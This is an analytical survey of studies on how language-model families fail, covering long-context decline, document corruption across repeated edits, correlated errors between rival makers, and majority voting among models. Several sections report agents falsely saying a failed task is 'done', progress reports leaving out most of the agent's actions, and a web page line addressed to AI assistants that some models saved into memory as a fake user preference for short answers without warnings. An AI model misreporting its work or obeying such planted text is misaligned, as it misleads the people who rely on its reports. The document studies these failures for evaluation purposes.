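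Chroma benefits from this finding because it sells a database that reduces how much text a model has to read, as The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* points out. Later work supports the general decline in performance with length, but gives less support to the differences between families.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about long passages, after removing the correct option from some of the questions. Models answered between 17% and 100% of these unanswerable questions instead of abstaining. Models from the same family can differ widely in how often they do this. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary questions, but the share of unanswerable questions they answered differed by 42 points. Adding a "none of these" option made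 every model answer fewer unanswerable questions, but it also made ten of the eleven models more likely to abstain when there was a correct answer.

The ranking of model families has also changed over time on a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong guesses. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), which tests models independently, found that Claude 4.1 Opus led because it rarely guessed wrong, while OpenAI's and xAI's models relied on knowing more answers. By late 2026, its *AA-Omniscience* page listed Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate and Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate. Models answer these questions from memory, not from a long document, but the change suggests that caution depends on how a company trained a particular version.

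### What newer models still miss

Finding a passage in a very long text is nearly a solved problem for the best models. One common test hides eight similar requests in a long conversation, and the model has to return the reply to a particular one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, against 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives no scores for rival models there, but CodingFleet, a company blog, reproduces an earlier OpenAI comparison that does:

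| | 128,000–256,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% |

On the longest inputs, GPT-5.4 was much closer to Claude and Gemini than to GPT-5.5. Gemini easily beat Claude on the shorter inputs but lost to it on the longer ones, so even between two specific versions, which one does better depends on input length.

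Models still struggle with tasks that require more than finding a passage. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Simple recall hardly declined, but models got worse at learning a pattern from the text or tracking how a situation changed. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the models whose performance collapsed as the questions got harder. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were worst at using evidence near the middle of the input, even in texts of at most 16,000 tokens.

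Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test on long medical records, scores completeness and accuracy separately. Claude models hold the top three places for completeness, led by Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 64.8% of its responses complete. GPT models hold the top three places for accuracy, led by GPT-6.2 Sol with a score of 98.9%.

The combined score measures the share of responses that were both complete and free of contradictions. Sonnet 5.5 scored only 41.7%, and another 23.1% of its responses were complete but contradicted the record. GPT-6.2 Sol isn't in the top three on this score, so it can't have scored above 41.7%. If accuracy means the share of responses without a contradiction, at most 1.1% of Sol's responses were complete but contradictory. In that case, at most about 43% of its responses were complete, and more than half left out something they needed.

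This is good evidence that the two models fail differently, and the top-three lists suggest that the difference extends to other recent Claude and GPT versions. The difference may only reflect how much the models write, since a longer answer covers more facts and has more room for errors. It's also roughly the reverse of Chroma's result, where Claude declined to answer and GPT answered wrongly. The tasks are very different, but a lasting family trait should have been more consistent across them.

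### Twenty edits to one document

A small loss is easy to overlook in a single edit, but it adds up over many. If each edit preserves 99% of a document, 20 edits preserve about 82% (0.99^20), or about 67% if each preserves 98%.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such losses with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order in a fresh session. If it does both perfectly, the result matches the original, so nobody has to write a reference answer for the split files. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, using real documents from 52 fields. They wrote a program for each field to compare the contents, so that in a recipe 0.2 kg of butter would match 200 g but not 800 g.

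| | Preserved after 2 edits | Preserved after 20 edits | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 66.0% | 53.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
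| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 35.8% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's average is close to the 99% example, but most of its loss came from occasional large drops rather than a steady 1% each time. For every model, drops of 10 points or more in one round trip caused over 80% of the loss, and most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had none. A document's owner who checks one edit will therefore often see a nearly perfect document and may wrongly conclude that the other edits are fine.

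Version matters more than family here as well. The two Gemini models ended 45 points apart, and OpenAI's models ranged from 10.0% to 71.5%. A short test wouldn't have predicted some of these differences. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

Laban and colleagues also split the losses into deleted and altered content. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. The researchers attribute this gap to ability rather than to a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, since weaker models in general mostly deleted content and leading models mostly altered it.

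Multiplying these shares by the total losses suggests that GPT-4o lost roughly 60 points to deletion and 25 to alteration, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost roughly 7 and 20. Alteration made up a larger share of Opus 4.6's losses because it deleted far less, not because it altered more. The comparison is a little unfair to Opus, because GPT-4o left much less text that it could alter. The shares also come from only 38 of the 52 fields. A second analysis, based on labelled failures, found a much smaller difference, with deletion making up 28% of failures for Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o.

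The test conditions also affect these numbers. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of 1,000-token documents but only 59.9% of 10,000-token documents. Removing irrelevant files from its input raised its overall result from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving it tools to read files and run code lowered the result to 68.3%, though the harness was basic. Python code was an exception to the general decline, since 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. A round trip can't show which of its two edits caused the damage. In about one edit in six, the model carried out only part of the instruction. Partial edits are probably easier to undo, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

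### Progress reports and memory notes

Coding agents leave most of their actions out of the reports they write on their own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined 5,115 coding sessions and found that the reports mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. The median session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Most of this omission is ordinary summarizing, since readers don't need to know every file the agent opened. When the developer later had to change or remove the agent's code, the share of actions reported was only about 1.6 percentage points lower, so that share is a poor indicator of problems with the code.

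Skipping a required report is a clearer failure. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes a small study in which models had to end each message with a tag marking the task as in progress or complete. They tended to leave out the tag while work was in progress. In repeated trials, one model left it out in all 77 attempts, another always left it out in some scenarios and never in others, and others varied at random. A comparison of model families that used only one scenario could therefore make the second model look perfectly reliable or completely unreliable.

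In long conversations, models can keep doing what they were told to do while increasingly breaking rules about what not to do. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5 still included a required incident number every time after 25 turns. But between turns 5 and 25, compliance with one prohibition fell from 73% to 20% for Mistral and from 60% to 10% for Qwen.

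Memory notes can cause omissions long after the agent writes them. Cahyono tested this with 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three critical points that an answer should include. In one condition, the assistant's memory contained a note that the user preferred short, simple answers. In another, the assistant summarized a web page for the user, then wrote its own memory notes. The page contained a line addressed to AI assistants, which some models saved as a request from the user for short answers without warnings.

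| | Answers missing a critical point, neutral memory | Same, user prefers short answers | Same, after the web page | Saved the planted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 93% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 84% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 34% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | No clear effect | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | No clear effect | 13% |

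When the user preferred short answers, 78% to 96% of the answers with a missing point did not indicate that anything was missing. The judges had a list of the critical points to look for, which should make them more reliable than judges who only ask whether something is missing.

The differences are large, and size doesn't explain them well, because Haiku and Luna are small models too. But the test includes only one model from each family, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is much older than the others, so the table can't show whether Gemini 4 would save the planted line.

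Telling models never to leave out important information mostly made them disclose omissions rather than fix them. The share of Gemini's answers with undisclosed omissions fell from 54% to 5%, but the share missing a critical point fell only from 68% to 58%. Having the model first list what the user must know, without seeing the user's preferences, restored more of the content in four of the five models. Fox and colleagues' judges also improved when they listed the facts before looking for them.

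### Does any family leave out one kind of content?

A model can omit a lot of bad news without omitting it selectively. Suppose Model A's summaries leave out 30% of the bad news and 30% of everything else, while Model B's leave out 20% of the bad news and 5% of everything else. Model A omits more bad news, but only Model B omits it at a higher rate than everything else. To show that a family of models omits bad news selectively, a study would need both rates for several versions from that family and for rival models.

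None of these studies shows that models selectively leave out bad news. Cahyono's results come closest because the missing points were often warnings. But Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to four after the planted preference, and an answer that short leaves out nearly everything. The planted preference also asked for warnings to be left out, so a model that dropped them was following what it took to be the user's wishes. Laban and colleagues counted how many parts of a document disappeared but didn't record whether those parts were good or bad news.

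The overstated research reports from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 look selective, but both models left out or played down much the same things, even though they come from rival companies. A study by the data company Toloka also gives some evidence of a shared weakness, as all 18 models in it tended to skip flags and notices.

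## Do models from rival companies make the same mistakes?

If two rival models both skip a required notice, they may share a weakness, or the notice may just be easy to miss. To tell which, researchers need to know how often two unrelated models would make the same mistake anyway.

### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Suppose two agents from different makers do the bakery's books and both get the profit wrong. If one reports £900 and the other £1,400, the owner can see that at least one figure is wrong. If both report £900 because both entered the rent twice, the owner may trust the figure because they agree.

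Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure this second kind of failure. They calculate how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions that both get wrong. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that pick a wrong option at random would agree a third of the time. With ten options, they would agree a ninth of the time.

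How often two models fail together is harder to interpret, because ability alone produces overlap. Two models that each fail a random 60% of questions will both fail on 36% of them on average, while two that each fail 10% will both fail on only 1%. The overlap grows when some questions are harder than others, because models of similar ability tend to miss the same hard questions even if they have nothing else in common.

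Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as they would by chance, given their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. For four-option questions, chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3, where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. Suppose two models give the same answer to 80% of questions. If both are 80% accurate, chance agreement is 65% and CAPA is 0.42. If both are 60% accurate, chance agreement is 41% and CAPA is 0.66. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers count as similar.

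CAPA doesn't correct for difficulty, because it assumes that an independent model's errors fall evenly across the questions. The two high jumpers would score 1. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains their main results.

### Exam questions

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on 60% of the questions both got wrong on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair added to its agreement, with the others held constant:

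| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same maker | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same architecture | not available | +7.6 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

On Helm, accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared maker in whether two models made the same mistakes. Models from different companies can still fail alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

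Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores.

Faulty answer keys could produce some of this trend. If the key to a question is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong in the same way. Suppose three questions in 100 have faulty keys, and a weak model and a strong model both answer those three correctly. If the weak model misses 40 of the other questions and the strong model misses five, the faulty keys account for three of the weak model's 43 recorded errors and three of the strong model's eight.

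Models that favor the same answer letter can also appear to share a misconception, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out. If two models each put 75% of their wrong answers on option C, they agree 59% of the time whatever the questions are about. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that letter preference was the largest shared pattern among 24 models after overall skill, but this result depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Weak models presumably guess more than strong ones, so letter preference doesn't easily explain why the most accurate models agree most.

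Agreement is also high on more recent exams. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It attributes this to attractive-looking wrong options.

Shared mistakes also affect AI judges, which produce many of the failure counts for agents. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer tends to mark it correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others and, after controlling for accuracy, found that each judge favoured models similar to itself. A judge can therefore favour some of the models it grades even if its developer made none of them.

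### Can ordinary writing predict shared mistakes?

Knowing who made two models gives only a rough idea of how similar they are. Tieman and Markou (2026) instead compared how models write in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and Grok versions, answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, and used a file compressor to measure how similar the answers were.

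A compressor stores a repeated pattern only once, so compressing two answers with similar patterns together takes little more space than compressing one. If two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 bytes together, the distance between them is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42. Tieman and Markou also scrambled every answer and repeated the comparison to remove similarity that came only from shared characters.

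They then counted the models' shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks. They estimated how strongly each question drew the other 36 models to the same wrong answer, rather than assuming that all wrong options are equally likely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. It barely varied with how similar the answers were in meaning (0.141 against 0.139).

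The link held on all ten benchmarks after the researchers controlled for ability and meaning, but it was weak. The average correlation was −0.216, which corresponds to about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs ranked. Compression can therefore help in choosing models that are less likely to fail together, but it reveals little about any particular pair. Even the least similar pairs shared more failures than would be expected by chance, although some of that excess probably comes from questions that are hard for all models. The study did not test agents, whose tools and memory could make their failures more or less alike.

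### Programs and forecasts

In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to agents built on 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen. They kept the 48 programs that passed an entry test and ran each on a million random inputs.

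At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with 115 inputs expected by chance. When both programs in a pair had some failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs from different agent systems (87 of 158) and 65% of pairs from the same system (34 of 52).

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Knight and Leveson's human programmers also failed on the same inputs in this task, so shared training data can't fully explain the agents' agreement.

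The 11 GPT programs that passed the entry test had no failures, while every other agent system produced some faulty programs. At least on this one specification, a mistake can therefore be common to many families and still be absent from one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly older or smaller models on 224 programming problems. About two thirds of the program pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. Programs by the same model had more similar failures than programs by different models. But stronger models had more distinctive failures, the opposite of what Kim and Goel found on exams. One possible reason is that a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. The study also excluded problems that nearly every model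 solved or failed, which may have affected the trend.

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), models often failed the same tasks. Four models each completed 43 of 61 tasks and failed 18, including nine that every model failed. Each model had nine other failures, and a typical pair shared three of them, which is only 20% of the other tasks that either model failed. Across all the tasks, a typical pair therefore shared 12 of its 18 failures, when chance alone would give about five.

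Forecasts show even higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and it puts typical correlations between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If the paper calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, the 0.77 exaggerates how alike the models are, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The comparison with people is more informative, provided the human studies measured errors the same way.

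### Toloka's study of office agents

Exam questions offer only a few wrong answers, but an agent updating a company's records can go wrong in many ways. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (De la Gueronniere, 2026) reports results from 75,172 graded runs of 18 models on about 1,000 private tasks in areas such as airlines, logistics and personnel work. Toloka, which sells data and evaluations to AI companies, ran each model up to five times on each task. A program compared the final database with an expert's answer, field by field, without an AI judge. The best model, GPT-5.5 at maximum reasoning, passed all five runs on 52% of tasks.

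When two leading models from different makers both failed a task, the analysis checked whether they had put the same wrong value in the same field. For comparison, it matched the same two models' errors on unrelated tasks from the same domain:

| | At least one identical error | Same most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models, same task | 74% | 49% |
| Rival models, unrelated tasks | 32% | 18% |
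| GPT-5.5 at two reasoning settings, same task | not given | 83% |

The match rate on unrelated tasks shows how often habits alone, such as always leaving a status field unchanged, would produce a match. Rival models matched more than twice as often on the same task as on unrelated tasks, but still much less often than GPT-5.5 matched itself.

Some of the expert answers used in the comparison may be wrong. Toloka flagged 187 tasks on which at least 12 models agreed with one another but not with the expert, but kept them because models can agree and still be wrong. De la Gueronniere argues that the flagged tasks affect the scores but not the overlap in errors. That seems too optimistic, because if an expert's answer is wrong, models that gave the right answer will appear to share an error.

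Toloka's scores allow a rough check. Without the flagged tasks, GPT-5.5's score at maximum reasoning rises from 49.2% to 62.7% in the six domains used for this analysis, so at least 42% of the tasks it didn't reliably pass must have been flagged. If the same share applies to the tasks that two rivals both failed, and they shared an error on every flagged one, they would have shared an error on about 55% of the others. That is well below 74% but well above 32%, so rivals would probably still share mistakes if the answer keys were better.

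Toloka's follow-up, *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, covers 28 models and gives almost the same result, 71% against 30%. It comes from the same company and uses the same benchmark, so it isn't an independent replication. The tasks are private, the analysis code is available only on request, and nobody outside Toloka appears to have repeated the study.

### Recognising a maker from its models' errors

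Models may share errors with everyone, so a raw match rate is a poor way to find family resemblance. In an invented example, maker A has models A1 and A2, and maker B has B1 and B2. The table gives how often each pair makes the same error, before and after a correction for each model's average:

| Pair | Raw match rate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 60% | +8.3 |
| B1 and B2 | 50% | +5.0 |
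| A1 and B1 | 50% | −1.7 |
| A1 and B2 | 45% | −3.3 |
| A2 and B1 | 45% | −3.3 |
| A2 and B2 | 40% | −5.0 |

A1's three match rates average 51.7%, A2's and B1's 48.3%, and B2's 45.0%. The overall average is 48.3%. A pair's corrected rate is its raw rate minus both models' averages, plus the overall average. For A1 and A2, that is 60 − 51.7 − 48.3 + 48.3, or +8.3. B1 and B2 have the same 50% raw rate as A1 and B1, but B2's average is lower than A1's. That rate is therefore higher than the averages predict for B1 and B2, and slightly lower than they predict for A1 and B1.

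With this correction, all 11 same-maker pairs in Toloka's study matched more than expected. OpenAI's pairs scored 24 to 33 points above their baseline, the pair of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 above, and the two Gemini models scored 14 above. This is good evidence that related models make some of the same distinctive errors, although the sample is smaller than the number of pairs suggests, because six of the 11 come from two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each run at two reasoning settings. In the larger follow-up, the closest match for 14 of the 28 models was another model from the same maker.

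Claude Opus 4.7's mistakes fit its family's pattern less well. Its strongest matches from other makers were all GPT models, and de la Gueronniere groups it with them rather than with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It still resembled the older Claude models somewhat, since every same-maker pair scored above zero. A company can apparently change much of a family's error pattern in one release.

DeepSeek V4, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 failed more like the Claude 4.6 models than like GPT. A second test accounted for how common each error was among other models that failed the same task. Compared with that baseline, the four Chinese models made the same errors as Claude 4.6 an average of 7.8 points more often, the same errors as GPT 4.4 points less often, and the same errors as Opus 4.7 about as often.

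Part of this resemblance could come from ability, because the four models' scores are closer to Claude 4.6's than to GPT's. After a correction for ability, pairing one of them with Claude 4.6 still added about ten points to the resemblance. That estimate depends on only two Claude models, and another Chinese model, Qwen 3.6, was closer to GPT. The pattern could come from training on Claude's answers or from training data that happens to overlap with Claude's, and Toloka can't tell which.

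*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link for Kimi. It compared customer-service agents on optional habits, such as checking a booking again before cancelling it, and excluded actions that every successful agent had to take. Models from the same family were 5.9 points more alike than models from different families. Kimi K2 with thinking was almost as similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (82.7%) as Claude Opus 4.1 was (83.0%).

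DeepSeek's older V3-0324, by contrast, was the least similar to Claude of all the models tested, at 71.5%. The two studies' results therefore match for Kimi but show no consistent pattern across Chinese models. Yang and colleagues also trained a model on another model's outputs and confirmed that its habits became more like that model's and less like those of an unrelated model. Copying can produce this kind of resemblance, but that doesn't prove that Moonshot copied Claude.

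*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) likewise found that ten coding agents could be told apart by their working habits, and that similar models, or models trained on one another's outputs, had similar habits. Some of these habits are harmless, so Toloka's identical wrong values are more direct evidence of shared mistakes.

### Saying "done" and doing too little

Toloka also recorded how often each agent ended a failed run by reporting that the task was done. GPT models did this in about 12% of their failed runs. Nearly all the others did it in 28% to 45%, with Qwen 3.6 highest and MiniMax M2.7 the main exception.

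GPT models said "done" less often than other models whether they had succeeded or failed, so making fewer false reports doesn't mean they were better at recognising failure. For 16 of the 18 models, the rate of saying "done" differed by less than five percentage points between passed and failed runs. A "done" from almost any of these models is therefore very weak evidence that the task succeeded.

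When the models made errors of judgment, they tended to do too little, such as setting a priority too low, leaving a problem unflagged or not passing a case to a person. Of the errors that had a clear direction, 65% were of this kind, or 62% without the flagged tasks. The share was 74% for fields meant to alert someone to a problem. All 18 models did too little more often than too much, with shares from 54% to 79%. In the follow-up, 27 of 28 models did, including Claude Fable 5 at 67%.

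An unbiased agent might not score 50%, though. If most tasks require a warning, an agent has more chances to omit one than to add an unnecessary one. Toloka reports that on tasks requiring a customer notification, 86% of the agent's errors in that field were failures to send one. But these tasks give an agent no chance to send an unneeded notification, so this figure can't show a preference for doing too little. A fair test would have equal numbers of tasks where a warning is right and where it is wrong.

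De la Gueronniere suspects that models are reluctant to raise problems because companies train them to be helpful and reassuring. That would explain why rival companies' models share the tendency, but Toloka did not test this explanation. The result is still the best evidence that selective omission may be common to every family, and it gives little reason to attribute the problem to one company.

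### How much do the models complement one another?

If models all failed on the same tasks, choosing between them would make no difference. Toloka used oracle selection, which picks the successful model in hindsight, to estimate how much choosing could help. Using the best model for each of the seven domains raised the share of tasks passed in all five runs from 52.3% to 54.5%. In the six domains used for the error analysis, picking the best of six leading models for each task raised that share from 48% to 69%. In the follow-up, the same method raised it from 57.8% to 74.3%.

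De la Gueronniere interprets the 21-point gain as a sign that the models are good at different things, but some of it may be luck. Suppose six identical models each pass a task in 80% of runs. Any one of them has a 33% chance of passing five times in a row (0.8⁵), but there is a 91% chance that at least one of the six will. Oracle selection would then show a large gain even though the models are identical. To measure how much the actual models complement one another, Toloka would have to compare six different models with six sets of runs from the best one.

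### How shared errors can leave room for a family profile

It can be possible to identify a model's maker from its errors even if rival models make most of the same ones. Suppose every model makes 20 errors on a set of tasks: 15 that all models make, three that only its family makes, and two that only it makes. The three family errors are enough to identify the maker, but a user who switched to a rival's model would still see 15 of the original 20 errors, compared with 18 after switching to another model in the same family.

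The errors that identify a model family may not all come from the same kind of failure. Toloka's method records that two agents wrote the same wrong status, but not why. One may have ignored contrary evidence while the other invented the value. A recognisable pattern of wrong values is therefore stronger evidence that models share an origin than that they have a trait such as confabulation.

Families can also differ in what they do when they can't solve a task. In Toloka's study, Claude models gave up or passed the task to a person in 6% to 8% of their failures, compared with 1% or less for GPT models. The tasks that Claude models abandoned were very hard, since only about 8% of the other models reliably solved them. This difference looks more like a family trait than most of the differences in database errors do. It matters because an owner can act on a task that an agent hands back.

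Models from rival companies sometimes share their main type of failure but differ in the rest. In *CrossSWE* (2026), coding agents had to change several connected projects at once. The leading cause of failure for every model was changes that didn't fit together, which accounted for 44.2% of GPT's failures, 41.2% of Claude's and 29.2% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's failures were spread more evenly, with 18.8% coming from changes that broke existing features. Even when models share a leading cause of failure, the specific mistakes behind it may differ.

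*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five rival models on 500 everyday calculations. The models tended to fail on the same problems, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.65, but their mix of errors differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash stood out for using the wrong method, which caused 17.8% of its errors, compared with 13.4% across all five models. But Gemini made fewer errors than most of the others, and multiplying its share by its total gives about 33 wrong-method errors, close to the average of about 30 for the other four models. Its share was higher mostly because it made fewer arithmetic and rounding mistakes.

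## Does mixing model families reduce failure?

The bakery's owner could give the same month's accounts to three agents from different makers and accept any profit figure that at least two agree on. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time and they fail independently, two or more are wrong 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³), so voting roughly halves the failure rate.

Models from different families don't fail independently, though. Suppose that in half of all months a common cause, such as a confusing invoice, makes the three agents succeed or fail together. The vote then fails in 20% of those months and 10.4% of the others, or 15.2% overall. If a common cause is present every month, the vote fails 20% of the time, as often as a single agent, which costs a third as much.

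These figures make voting look a little worse than it is, because two wrong agents may report different amounts. In that case there is no majority, and the owner knows to check.

Weak members can also make a majority vote less reliable than the best agent alone. If one agent fails 10% of the time and the other two each fail 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 13.2% of the time, even when all three fail independently.

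### Voting on exam questions

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a vote among its 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

The paper attributes the disappointing vote to shared errors and concludes that reliability has to come from better models or better sources, not from consensus. That conclusion is too strong, because the vote also gave Command R, which scored 57.7%, the same weight as Gemini. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average of about 75%. A vote among the four strongest models, which came from four different makers and all scored above 85%, would have been a better test of mixing.

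The 98.4% is also weak evidence of what the models collectively know, because fifteen random guesses at a four-option question would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, compared voting within one family and across families on 200 radiology questions. Each team had three models, which answered either from memory or with retrieved reference articles:

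| Team | Accuracy, from memory | Accuracy, with articles | All three gave the same wrong answer, from memory | Same, with articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 14B and 32B | 80.0% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large 3 | 80.0% | 86.5% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 | 86.5% | 86.0% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5% | 87.0% | 7.0% | 9.0% |

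The last two figures in the second row follow from the averages that the study gives for all four teams.

A unanimous wrong answer is the worst outcome for a user, because the vote gives no sign of a problem. Mixing model families should make such answers less common. When answering from memory, the all-Qwen team and the first mixed team were equally accurate, but the Qwen models agreed on a wrong answer 15 times and the mixed team 9 times. When the teams had articles to use, the counts were 11 and 12, so the earlier difference may be chance.

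On average, the four teams were less accurate than their best members and made more errors that could harm a patient. Asking one model the same question repeatedly and taking its most common answer did little better. When eight models each answered questions from memory, usually 20 times per question, this method raised their average accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0%.

A short explanation by clinicians helped far more than either kind of voting, raising the average accuracy of 34 models from 73.5% to 94.1%. The clinicians knew the right answer when they wrote it, so this gain is an upper limit. Retrieved articles raised the average by only 2.5 points.

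### Several versions of one program

Programs are well suited to voting because a computer can run several versions on the same input and compare the outputs. The interceptor programs that Ron and colleagues collected often shared the same geometry mistake, yet voting still helped. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and counted a group as failing on an input when at least two of its members failed. On average, a single program failed on 387 of a million inputs, and a group of three failed on 131.

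Most of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all the failures in the collection. The other programs averaged about 173 failures each. Voting did much less to correct the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. About 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. But every GPT program that passed the entry test also had no failures, so anyone who happened to choose that family would not have needed voting.

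Nogueira and colleagues divided the reliability gained by voting by the gain they calculated for a group whose members fail independently. For example, if voting raises reliability from 88% to 90%, but would raise it to 93% if failures were independent, the score is 0.4.

| Group | Score, three versions | Score, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
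| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different programming languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

There is good evidence for mixing models. In groups of three, all 12 models gained more from being combined with other kinds of model than with more copies of themselves. Varying a single model's prompt, such as by asking it to be more creative, made almost no difference. The best-matched pair was OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least. Groups drawn from those two models scored 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five.

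Mixing model families still didn't beat using the best model alone. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, produced a correct program 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone. Nogueira and colleagues recommend testing the strongest single model before paying for several.

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write solutions to three old programming problems and compared these with solutions that people had submitted to a website years earlier. They counted a pair of programs as failing only when both programs failed. Their results are therefore an upper limit on how reliable a pair can be, because no method of combining two programs can do better than choosing the right one every time.

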